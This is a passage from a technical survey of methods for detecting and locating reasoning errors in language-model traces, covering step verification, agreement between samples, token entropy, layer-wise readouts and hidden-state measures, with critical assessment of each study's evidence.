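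If PRO's advantage comes from following errors back to their source, it should grow as errors travel further. Wang and colleagues tested this using Llama-3.3-70B on an arithmetic task of adjustable depth. On the smallest version of the task, GoV scored 99.4% and PRO 98.4%. On the largest, GoV fell to 46.6% and PRO to 56.5%. This is good evidence for their explanation, although it comes from one model and an artificial task.

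They also removed parts of PRO to see which ones mattered, using Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K:

| Version | First errors located (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward check only | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Without the check against the next step | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| Without the finer look at links | 50.7 | 64.5 |
| Without the search for a source | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| Full method | 68.1 | 79.1 |

Checking each step against the next made error location less accurate unless the search for a source followed, probably because many errors are visible in the step where they occur. If step 3 contains a new error, the link from step 2 to step 3 fails and the check flags step 2, one step too early. The search can then move the flag to a later step as well as an earlier one. With this model, the full method located the same share of errors as GoV, so much of the improvement in the table makes up for a weak forward check.

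### When one wrong flag spreads

PRO's forward check uses all the earlier steps together and doesn't record which of them the current step relies on. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that records these dependencies. It splits a trace into sentences, and GPT-5 lists the earlier sentences that each checkable sentence relies on. To find factual errors, a fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. To find logical errors, GPT-5 translates each sentence and its premises into formulas, and the Z3 solver tests whether the sentence follows from them. The solver compares the trace with itself, but the web search uses outside evidence, so ReasonDiag is more than a coherence measure.

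Chen and colleagues designed the tool to miss as few errors as possible. It flags a factual claim if web sources conflict or it finds no sources, and any unstated assumption can make the solver reject a step. They tested it on 13 DeltaBench traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. DeltaBench leaves out some errors that the model later corrected, so ten annotators relabelled the sentences.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
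|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no question about each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, adapted DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

ReasonDiag found more of the errors, but on average about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Its recall was higher than the yes-or-no question's in seven of the 13 traces and lower in three. The two GPT-5 prompts differed more from each other than GPT-5 did from the tool, which is a reason to be careful with claims about what a model can or cannot find.

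Across all 13 traces, 44% of the false alarms were flags that had spread from other steps. One trace included the correct statement that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6). The fact-checker found a related but different claim on the web and marked the statement as refuted. ReasonDiag then flagged 18 steps in a row because of that one mistake. A second burst of flags in the same trace covered 98 steps, and precision for the whole trace was 0.08.

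The same links make the false alarms quicker to clear, because a reader who follows a burst back to its first step has only that step to judge. Readers can trace real errors the same way. In a user study, a mathematics student followed the links back from the wrong answer of a 97-step trace and found a subtraction in which the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands but had never reduced the thousands digit.

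### Comparing a step with other traces

Agreement between samples can also locate an error if the comparison covers the steps as well as the answers. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sample several traces of one problem and compare each step of a trace with every other trace. The model itself judges whether the other trace supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0), and the step's score is a weighted sum of these values.

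Suppose we have four other traces of the pens problem. Three have 12 × 8 = 96, and one has 98, like the trace being checked. With equal weights, step 1 scores 1 − 3 = −2. Step 2 also scores −2, because the same three traces have 81 pens left instead of 83. They contradict the later steps in the same way, so the first negative score marks the first invalid step. A check within the trace would have to redo the multiplication to find that step.

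This works best when the traces use similar methods. If the others use a different method, they may never include the number of pens in the boxes, and step 1 then scores 0. A sound but unusual trace gets many zeros too, so a lack of support is much weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction is.

Hu and colleagues used the scores to reward steps during training, not to locate errors, so their results don't show how often the first negative score falls where the error is. Their version also gives more weight to traces with a correct final answer, so it needs the answer key. It is a coherence measure only if all traces are weighted equally.

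They do provide some evidence that other samples would often contradict a faulty step. They gave 2,500 problems to two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and had a much larger model find the faulty step in each wrong trace. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model wrote a separate question about that fact. In nearly 70% of the wrong traces, the small model had made a factual error but answered the separate question correctly.

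Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model. This comparison alone doesn't establish that, because a second attempt in the same context might also have been right. Either way, most of these errors didn't come from stable false beliefs, so fresh samples have a reasonable chance of exposing them.

### Uncertainty about the whole argument

*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) also compares the reasoning in different samples, but it produces one score per problem. It samples 20 short traces in which the model states which earlier steps each step depends on. GPT-4o breaks the steps into simple facts, and the software turns each trace into a graph with facts as points and dependencies as arrows.

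To compare two graphs, the software matches their facts by meaning and adds up the cost of the differences, including any facts or arrows left over. Dividing this cost by the average number of facts gives a difference g. Then

similarity = 0.4 × similarity of conclusions + 0.6 × exp(−5g²)

distance = 1 − similarity

coherence = 1 / (1 + average distance over all pairs)

Revalor and colleagues illustrate this with a laptop that has 2% of its battery left, a charger within reach and a user who needs to keep working. Of five traces, two end with plugging in the charger, for much the same reasons. Their conclusions have a similarity of 0.98 and g is 0.18, so the distance between them is only 0.10. The other three end with dimming the screen. Two of these rely on a made-up danger in charging a nearly empty battery, and one gives no reason to prefer dimming to charging. A majority vote picks dimming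 the screen. GraphEval picks the trace that is closest to the rest and whose facts recur most often in them, here one that uses the charger.

The uncertainty score (1 − coherence) was tested on three models and six benchmarks. In 16 of the 18 combinations, higher uncertainty went with lower measured dependence of the model's answer on its written steps. Most of the correlations were weak, with medians between −0.13 and −0.19 for the three models. The strongest was −0.54, for DeepSeek R1 on a 2026 mathematics competition. The score is therefore of some use across many problems but of little use for a single one.

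Compared with majority voting, choosing the most central trace lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 7.6 points on GSM8K and 9.0 points on medical questions, but raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy on five of the six benchmarks.

For each fact in a trace, GraphEval computes the share of other traces that contain a similar fact. A low share might point to an error, but Revalor and colleagues use this measure only to choose between traces. It may also be too coarse for arithmetic. Two facts match if their vectors are similar enough, so "the boxes hold 98 pens" may well match "the boxes hold 96 pens". The method of Hu and colleagues would count the same pair as a contradiction.

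### Detectors that seem to read the reasoning

A detector that takes in a whole trace may still get most of its information from the last line. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two controls that test for this. FORCE replaces the final answer in every trace with the right one, and REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. Both leave the reasoning and the original labels unchanged, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should still separate the traces labeled right from those labeled wrong. In the pens trace, FORCE would change the final answer to 27 but leave the error 12 × 8 = 98 in step 1.

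They applied the controls to eight detectors, using five models and four benchmarks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 under FORCE every time, because it measures disagreement among answers and FORCE makes all the answers the same.

The results for RACE are more informative, because RACE is meant to assess the reasoning as well as the answer. With Gemma-3-27B on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. A score of 0.24 means it usually rated the originally right traces as more suspicious than the originally wrong ones. Averaged over all 20 combinations, it scored 0.53 under FORCE and 0.60 under REMOVE, so it was not much better than chance when it could not rely on the original answers.

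Zollicoffer and colleagues then built a detector, TRACT, from 11 simple features of the text. Some describe a single trace, such as the number of question marks per step, whether hedging words become more common, and how irregular the step lengths are. Others measure whether different traces use the same words in the middle and at the end. TRACT averaged 0.67 under FORCE and 0.68 under REMOVE, with individual results from 0.45 to 0.84. It is stable mostly by design, because it excludes the lines that give the answer.

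TRACT shows that text other than the announced answer contains some evidence of error, but it doesn't check any of the reasoning. Changing 98 to 96 in the pens trace would leave every single-trace feature the same. On MATH-500, the features based on shared words and repeated names reached 0.80 alone, so much of the evidence there is again agreement between samples. Some of it may even be agreement about the answer, because deleting a line that reads "Final answer: 28" does not delete the 28 from step 4.

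Both controls also label a trace by whether its original answer is correct. On hard problems this is a poor label for the reasoning, since Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in half of the traces that reached right answers on Omni-MATH. A detector could correctly flag such a trace as suspicious and be penalized for it.

Answer cues can still be useful. When Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with the best of the other detectors for each model, average AUROC rose by 5 to 20 points. But a high AUROC on ordinary traces is not evidence that a detector can tell a good step from a bad one. Testing that requires traces with labeled steps, and even on those a method can score well without using the content of the steps. Errors in ProcessBench tend to come early, often in the first four steps of GSM8K and MATH solutions. A rule that always predicts an error at the same early step would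 therefore be a useful baseline, like the trace-length rule that Subhnil and colleagues used.

### Errors that fit everything around them

Suppose a model misreads the 15 pens as 12 and writes 96, 84, 28. Each step follows from the one before, and the division comes out exactly, so comparing the steps with each other doesn't reveal the mistake. PRO's forward check includes the problem, so it can catch the mistake if the checking model reads the number correctly. If that model misreads the problem in the same way, the trace passes.

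PRO searches for the source of an error only after an alarm, so the search doesn't help with such a trace. It also doesn't help when a model treats 12 × 8 as 99 and writes 99, 84, 28. If the forward check accepts the multiplication, the later numbers are all whole and consistent, so PRO reports no error and doesn't rewrite any steps.

Other samples expose either mistake as long as most of them avoid it. If every sample contains the same error, comparing them makes it look well supported. If four other traces all write 12 × 8 = 98, Hu and colleagues' method gives step 1 the highest possible score, +4. Revalor and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced a growing share of the 20 traces with near-copies of one of them. Coherence stayed low until about 40% were copies, then climbed to around 0.9, whether or not the copied reasoning was sound.

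A model checking its own trace may likewise repeat its original mistake. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models, although its own errors may have been harder to find. A different model may not make the same mistake. A solver such as Z3 would reject 12 × 8 = 98 no matter how many samples contained it, provided the language model had translated the step into a formula correctly.

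## Uncertainty along a single trace

A model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens as it writes, so saving them takes no extra runs, unlike checking steps or sampling more traces. They show where one token had almost all the probability and where the probability was spread across several.

### Measuring hesitation at one token

Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely next token, p₂ that of the second most likely, and so on. Then

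entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

margin = p₁ − p₂

negative log-likelihood = −ln p₁

When a model is uncertain about the next token, its entropy and negative log-likelihood are high and its margin is small. Many studies use the negative log-likelihood of the token the model generated, which isn't always the most likely one. Thoria and colleagues use these three measures and two more: the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%, and the share of tokens that are at least 90% as likely as the top one.

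Suppose a model has just written "12 × 8 =" and only three tokens could plausibly come next:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Negative log-likelihood | Tokens to reach 90% | Share near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96: 0.97, 98: 0.02, 86: 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 96: 0.45, 98: 0.42, 86: 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3 | 2/3 |

If the probabilities of 96 and 98 in the first row were swapped, the model would almost certainly write the wrong product, but all five measures would stay the same, because they depend on how the probability is spread and not on which token has most of it. They therefore can't distinguish a confident error from a confident correct step. Hesitation can also be harmless, as when a model splits its probability between "so" and "therefore". As Althoubi's fits for Qwen3 suggested, confidence doesn't always accompany correct answers.

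### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues asked how much of a trace is needed to predict that its answer is wrong. They took one trace per problem from models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school and competition mathematics, graduate science questions and coding problems. They computed the average and maximum of the five measures over the first 128 tokens of each trace, trained a logistic regression to predict failure from these ten numbers, and tested it on traces not used in training. They repeated this for the first 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and for the whole trace. Computing the measures doesn't require the right answer, but training the classifier does, so the full method is closer to a probe than to a pure coherence measure.

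The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. These two cases show the patterns they found:

| | 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, coding problems | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

(Only scores in the same row are comparable, because failure rates differ between rows.)

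They call the first pattern *committed failure* because they think the model settles on a wrong approach early and its later hesitation is just noise. The *commitment point* is the early window that best predicts failure, here 256 tokens. They call the second pattern *persistent uncertainty* because evidence of failure builds up until the end, and no early window predicts failure as well as the whole trace.

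Of 23 configurations, they classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. They report that their predictions held in 20, with an early window beating the whole trace in all 14 committed configurations and no early window beating it in six of the nine persistent ones. The early window's average advantage in the committed group was small, at 0.013.

### How strong the evidence is

The result of 14 out of 14 was guaranteed because Thoria and colleagues classify a configuration as committed only if its best early window beats the whole trace, then test the committed group for the same thing. The persistent group has a similar problem. By definition, no early window should beat the whole trace there, so the three exceptions don't fit the group.

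Picking the best of up to six windows also favours commitment. If early windows were no better or worse than the whole trace, noise would put each one ahead about half the time, and the best of six would be ahead much more often. A fairer test would choose the pattern and the window using half the problems and check them on the other half.

Many of the labels are uncertain too. Qwen3.5-2B on GSM8K is labelled "committed", but its best early window led by 0.005 (95% interval −0.036 to +0.045). Qwen3.5-122B on coding problems is labelled "persistent", but a 128-token window led by 0.016 (−0.051 to +0.082). The result for Gemma on coding problems is more convincing, with a lead of 0.056 (0.015 to 0.105), although this is still the best of several windows.

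Nineteen of the 23 configurations are separate pairs of a model and a dataset, and the other four are difficulty levels of MATH-500 for Gemma4-31B. Across all of MATH-500, no early window beat the full trace for Gemma, but three of the four levels counted as committed. Thoria and colleagues split the dataset because they thought the combined result mixed different patterns. Without the split, they report success in 17 of 20 cases.

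They also excluded ten configurations. Some had too few failures to analyse, such as Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, which got only 1.1% of the problems wrong. That reason is sensible, but they also excluded configurations with a failure rate below 15% or above 60% if the classifier's AUROC was below 0.55. This criterion depends partly on the result, because it removes cases where the method did not work. Four more exclusions involved law-school questions, which they ruled out of scope after every configuration fell outside the workable range. A new user therefore can't assume that either pattern will appear in their own data.

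### Hesitation or just length

Wrong traces are often longer than right ones, and the maximum of any measure tends to rise as a trace gets longer. A classifier can therefore appear to detect hesitation when it is mostly detecting length. To prevent this, Thoria and colleagues removed all the text after the final answer, but the traces still differ in length, since one may take 500 tokens to reach its answer and another 3,000. These differences would mostly help the whole-trace classifier, so they could make a configuration look persistent when it isn't.

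In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) found a large effect of this kind in DeepConf, a related method that scores a trace by its lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces of the same problem, using 16 traces per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, preferring shorter traces gave an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.585 for the confidence score. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, its AUROC was 0.49 on MATH-500 and 0.52 on GSM8K, which is no better than chance.

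This happens because confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low average. Within single long traces, the lowest average kept falling as Mallappa included more tokens, but it fell much less when the tokens were shuffled. The study covers only one small model, and DeepConf's reported gains come from much larger ones. Still, it shows why any claim about uncertainty needs a comparison with length alone.

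### What the commitment point locates

The commitment point is calculated for a model across a dataset, not for each trace. For Gemma on coding problems, it is 256 tokens, the window that best separates failed traces from successful ones overall. The first invalid step may come at token 40 in one failed trace and at token 900 in another. The method chooses from only six early windows and never checks where any error is.

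Even for the dataset as a whole, the best window length need not mark the point where the model commits to an approach. If a trace has an entropy of 1 at each of its first 50 tokens and 0.1 at every later token, its average entropy is 0.28 over the first 256 tokens but only 0.12 over the first 2,048. A trace with an entropy of 0.1 throughout averages 0.10 over both windows. A longer window can therefore hide early uncertainty by averaging it with later tokens, whether or not the model had settled on an approach.

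One model can also fail in several ways on the same kind of task. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) studied logic puzzles that ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of conditions. When a solution existed, failing traces gradually narrowed into repetitive checking, but when none existed, they followed the wrong procedure. Using a single commitment point for all the puzzles would combine these two kinds of failure.

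### Whether to sample again

If a model's uncertainty persists, Thoria and colleagues expect its answers to differ between runs, so resampling and comparing the answers makes sense. If the model commits to an error, they expect new samples to repeat it. Agreement between samples may then be misleading, so it makes more sense to try another model or approach.

This is a reasonable first guess, but the pattern alone doesn't establish it. One unlucky early token can commit a trace to a bad approach, and the next sample may take a better one. Resampling repeats the error only if most traces commit to the same bad approach. A few extra samples can distinguish these cases, but the patterns can't, because they come from one trace per problem.

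Thoria and colleagues tested the idea with 15 samples per question on GPQA. They ranked questions by the confidence of a single trace and skipped self-consistency for the most confident ones. For Gemma, which they had classified as committed, they could skip 30% of questions without missing any of the 20 on which self-consistency failed. For Qwen3.5-9B, which they had classified as persistent, they could skip 20% without missing any of 24, but they missed about two when they skipped 30%. This difference is too small to show that the two patterns need different treatment.

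Another result goes against their explanation. For all three models they tested, agreement between samples predicted failure far better than single-trace uncertainty did, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42. Adding the uncertainty measures helped Gemma least, by 0.026, compared with 0.035 and 0.045 for the two persistent models, but it should have helped Gemma most if committed failures made agreement unreliable. All three gains could be noise.

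Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tested directly which failures another attempt can rescue. They used small models, mostly Qwen3 versions with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Besides retrying, they raised the temperature at one point in the trace or mixed in the preferences of the base model, the version from before the extra training in reasoning. Raising the temperature never changes which token is most likely, but mixing can:

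mixed score = 0.7 × trained model's score + 0.3 × base model's score

Suppose the trained model scores 98 one point higher than 96, while the base model scores 96 three points higher than 98. The mixture, which weights the trained model by 0.7 and the base model by 0.3, scores 96 higher by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points.

Of 1,423 failed cases, each a problem paired with a model, retrying was enough in 43% and nothing they tried worked in 20%. In the other 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and some other intervention did at least five points better. Islah and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart using three features of the failed traces:

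- how widely the trained model departed from the base model
- how concentrated those departures were
- how much a change of temperature could matter at the largest one

Retrying rescued 39.6% of cases in a group with sharp, concentrated departures and 65.1% in a group with no dominant pattern. But about 80% of the first group came from two small models on GPQA, while much of the second came from easier tasks. Much of the difference might therefore have been predictable from the dataset.

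A rule that chose an intervention from the three features rescued 37.3% of all cases, about the same as retrying, which rescued 37.2%. The rule did 12.2 points better than retrying on the 37% of cases where another intervention beat retrying, and 7.2 points worse on the rest. Islah and colleagues defined the first group by its outcomes, so a user can't know in advance which cases belong to it. The features may still contain useful information.

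The results also give little reason to trust the position the features identify. In cases where another intervention beat retrying, mixing in the base model at a random position outperformed mixing it in at the detected position by 6.9 points for the Qwen3 models. The detected position did better by 11.4 points in a second model family, and the two tied in a third.

According to the paper's full title, reading the traces does not show what is fixable, but the paper's results are mixed. Having the model explain its own mistake and then revise its answer rescued more problems than mixing at the detected position in two of six comparisons, fewer in three and the same number in one.

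Returning to an earlier step instead of starting again helps only if the trace began correctly. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failures by a model that was right 27.8% of the time on average. The method could locate a false equation in 32.9% of them, and about half of those equations were in the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning before the first false equation. Telling the model what was wrong raised the success rate of a retry from 15.1% to 18.5%.

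### Uncertainty from step to step

In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) measured uncertainty about the final answer rather than about the next token. After each step, Zhao sampled five short continuations and computed the entropy of their final answers. This requires extra runs but uses far fewer tokens than sampling many full traces. Zhao called a trace monotone if the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

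On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen2.5-7B got 93.2% of problems right when its entropy trace was monotone and 81.7% when it wasn't. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. In a pilot with 300 problems, the total fall in entropy did not predict correctness, so Zhao concluded that the shape of the path matters rather than the size of the fall.

Cochran (2026) repeated the study with four models in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, after publicly registering the analysis plan. Zhao's finding that monotone traces are more accurate held up. For the same Qwen model, they were more accurate by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 points on MATH-500. The number of times entropy rose predicted errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Zhao's finding that the total fall in entropy is unrelated to correctness did not generalise, because the two were related in six of the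 eight combinations.

The entropy after the last step is a simpler measure, and it did better than either. In all eight combinations, it separated right from wrong answers better than the monotone test did. Some of this advantage comes from the scoring, since Cochran used the same five samples to compute the final entropy and to decide whether the answer was right. In a smaller run that scored the trace's own answer instead, the AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still above the monotone test's 0.541.

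The monotone test was little use on a model trained on long reasoning traces, because only about 1% of its traces passed. Longer traces have more chances for entropy to rise, and Cochran's token limit also cut many of them short.

Neither study tested whether entropy rises at the faulty step. In the pens trace that starts with 12 × 8 = 98, the five continuations after step 1 might give 27 three times, 28 once and 17 once. After step 2, three might give 28 and two 27, and after steps 3 and 4 all five might give 28. The entropy would fall from 0.95 to 0.67 to 0 and stay at 0, so the trace would be monotone even though the model became certain of the wrong answer. In Zhao's pilot, 31.2% of the monotone traces were wrong.

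### Pointing an auditor to a step

Entropy may be more useful for suggesting where to look than for deciding what is wrong. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) marked steps with unusually high entropy in individual Qwen3-8B traces on competition mathematics, but inspecting these peaks did not reliably separate right traces from wrong ones. In *MedEvo*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a trace already known to have failed, use entropy to select a small part of it, and have a stronger model check that part.

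Their method repairs reasoning about medical images. It scores each step by combining its token entropy with how far that entropy exceeds the average of up to three preceding steps. It then directs the auditor, GPT-5.6-sol, to the highest-scoring step and its two neighbours. The auditor has the images, the question and the failed trace, but not the right answer. It decides whether there is an error and how much of the trace to keep, and the original model rewrites the rest.

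In their data, the share of steps that were wrong rose from 16.2% in the lowest entropy band to 64.1% in the highest. Using entropy to guide the auditor also increased the share of repairs that passed all their checks, from 19.8% to 25.2% with one attempt per trace and from 35.8% to 40.9% with eight. Human reviewers approved 84.5% of the auditor's choices of where to restart, but that figure measures the whole system, not entropy alone.

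The pointer can still miss a confident error. If a model writes 12 × 8 = 98 with low entropy, and entropy first rises at 27.67 pens in step 3, the pointer will mark step 3. The auditor's window then covers steps 2 to 4 and leaves out the multiplication in step 1.

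## Agreement between layers and the path of hidden states

If a model writes 12 × 8 = 98 and assigns high probability to the wrong answer, its output probabilities don't reveal the error. But those probabilities come only from the last layer. An earlier layer may have favoured 96, or the hidden state may have followed an unusual path as the model produced the wrong number. Several methods look for such signs inside the network, and most give one score for a whole trace.

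### Reading a prediction from an earlier layer

The logit lens comes from a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as applying the network's own output conversion to an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, W is the matrix that normally converts the last hidden state into a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

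Ordinary training optimizes only the last layer's predictions, so earlier layers need not make sense when read this way. The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a small correction for each layer, and *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) describes it as more reliable.

### Counting the layers that agree

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used the logit lens to score a model's confidence in its answer. For a network with L layers,

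internal consistency = earlier layers whose answer matches the last layer's / (L − 1)

Suppose a network with nine layers has written the faulty pens trace and must now say whether it is true that each class gets 28 pens. The most likely answer at each layer is:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | False | False | True | False | False | False | True | True | True |

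Three of the eight earlier layers agree with the last one, so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. This low score correctly suggests that the answer may be wrong. If all nine layers had favoured "True", the score would have been 1, but the answer would still have been wrong.

The raw readings can be badly biased. In Llama-2-7B, the next-to-last layer gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore adjusted each layer's readings so that both answers came up equally often across a dataset. This suits their datasets, which they had balanced between true and false, but it could introduce errors where most of the right answers are the same.

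They then sampled 40 traces per question and gave each trace's vote a weight equal to its internal consistency. These are the average accuracies on four true-or-false tasks:

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Vote using token margin | Vote using layer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
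| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Xie and colleagues report gains of 1.8 to 4.9 points, but they compare 40 weighted traces with a single answer. The gain was 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain majority vote, and only 0.2 to 1.2 points over a vote that uses the margin between the two most likely answer tokens, which doesn't require reading earlier layers. All four models are now very old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

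The score also can't locate an error, because it is computed from the layers only at the answer token. In one logic puzzle about invented creatures, Mistral-7B had to decide whether Polly, a "jompus", is amenable. A correct trace scored 0.875 and an incorrect one 0.656. The lower score doesn't show that the incorrect trace went wrong in its second sentence, which stated that jompuses are impuses although no premise supports this.

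### Late-settling tokens in reasoning models

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models by applying the logit lens to every token of a trace. They measured how far each layer's probabilities were from the last layer's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where this distance is 0.5 or below. In a network with 36 layers, a token counts as late-settling if it settles at layer 31 or later. The score for a trace is its share of late-settling tokens.

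Traces with more late-settling tokens were more often right. This does not necessarily contradict Xie and colleagues' finding that agreement between layers is a sign of correctness, because the two scores cover different tokens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* looked at the answer itself and found that wrong answers tend to settle later, which is consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding. The relationship was positive in 97% of its comparisons but weak, with 80% of the correlations below 0.3.

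The mix of tokens probably also affects the score of a whole trace. Chen and colleagues show an example in which words such as "and" settle early while the results of calculations settle late. A trace full of filler would then have a lower score than one made up mostly of calculation. Late settling after "12 × 8 =" would also be normal, not a sign of a mistake.

Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the score and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30. Preferring shorter traces gave an average correlation of 0.594 and beat the score in 12. Chen and colleagues sorted the traces into five groups by score and used each group's average accuracy, so each correlation comes from only five points. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual traces, so a score can have a correlation of 0.9 between groups and still be a poor detector.

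It is also unclear how much information earlier layers add to the last one. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) measured uncertainty with the logit lens and found that it separated right from wrong answers best at the last layer. A similar but weaker difference appeared several layers earlier. That earlier difference is useful for changing a prediction before it reaches the output, which was the study's aim, but it gives little reason to prefer an earlier layer for detecting wrong answers.

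### Checking for an answer after every step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the layers at the end of each step instead of only at the answer. They studied nine models, including three that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They counted a model as committed once the right answer's token had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the text had already stated that answer. Commitment and text matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches they classified, the model kept writing while the probability of the answer hardly changed.

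This suggests that many steps come after the model has settled on an answer, so an error in one of them may not have affected the result. But the threshold may exaggerate how early models commit. On a question with two possible answers, a completely undecided model could give each a probability near 0.5 and count as committed. Li and colleagues got stable results with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

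Their measure requires the right answer, so it is not a coherence measure. It also doesn't work for finding errors, because it follows only the probability of the correct answer, 27. A model that settles firmly on 28 pens therefore counts as uncommitted.

### Measuring movement through the layers

Hidden states can also be compared directly, without turning them into words. In 2024, Yiming Wang and co-workers proposed Chain-of-Embedding, which measures how far the hidden state moves from one layer to the next and how much its direction changes. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) gives these formulas for the two quantities:

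magnitude = (1/L) × Σ ‖h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1)‖ / ‖h_L − h₁‖

angle = (1/L) × Σ angle(h_ℓ, h_(ℓ−1)) / angle(h_L, h₁)

The sums run from layer 2 to layer L. Suppose a network with three layers has hidden states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The state moves a distance of 1 in each of two steps, and the direct distance from start to end is √2, so the magnitude is (1/3) × 2/√2, or 0.47. A straight path would give 1/3, the lowest possible value. Chain-of-Embedding combines magnitude and angle into a single score.

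CoT-Kinetics (Bi et al., 2025) treats the hidden state's path through the layers like the motion of a particle in a force field. It computes an energy from this motion and also gives the trace a single score.

Chain-of-Embedding doesn't need training, but its score can rank incorrect answers above correct ones. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested two versions of it on MATH-500. One version had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.29 to 0.42 for three Qwen3 reasoning models. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.29 into 0.71, but the user needs traces with known answers to find out whether to reverse it.

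*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.75 for Chain-of-Embedding on MATH with another version of Qwen3-4B. So even knowing the model's family isn't enough to tell whether high or low scores indicate a correct answer. The paper's results for CoT-Kinetics were no more consistent, with AUROCs on GSM8K ranging from 0.33 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.74 for Qwen3-4B.

Another possible diagnostic compares the two parts of a layer, attention and the feed-forward part. In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained probes for activities such as recalling knowledge or calculating, then checked whether both parts moved a probe's score in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). In three of four sizes of Qwen2.5, the average was lower in failed traces than in successful ones. It fell sharply in the 3-billion-parameter model (−0.50 to −0.95) and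 slightly in the 14-billion one (−0.56 to −0.60). In the 1.5-billion model it rose from −0.70 to −0.50. These negative averages show that the two parts usually oppose each other even in successful traces, so conflict between them is not in itself a sign of failure.

### A statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search looks for consistency between a statement and its negation, like some of the tests on related questions, but it uses hidden states instead of written answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It works as follows:

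1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Is 12 × 8 equal to 98? Yes" and "Is 12 × 8 equal to 98? No".
2. Record the hidden state for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate.
3. Train a probe that turns each hidden state into a probability that the version is true.

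The training doesn't use the right answers. For each pair, it minimises

loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

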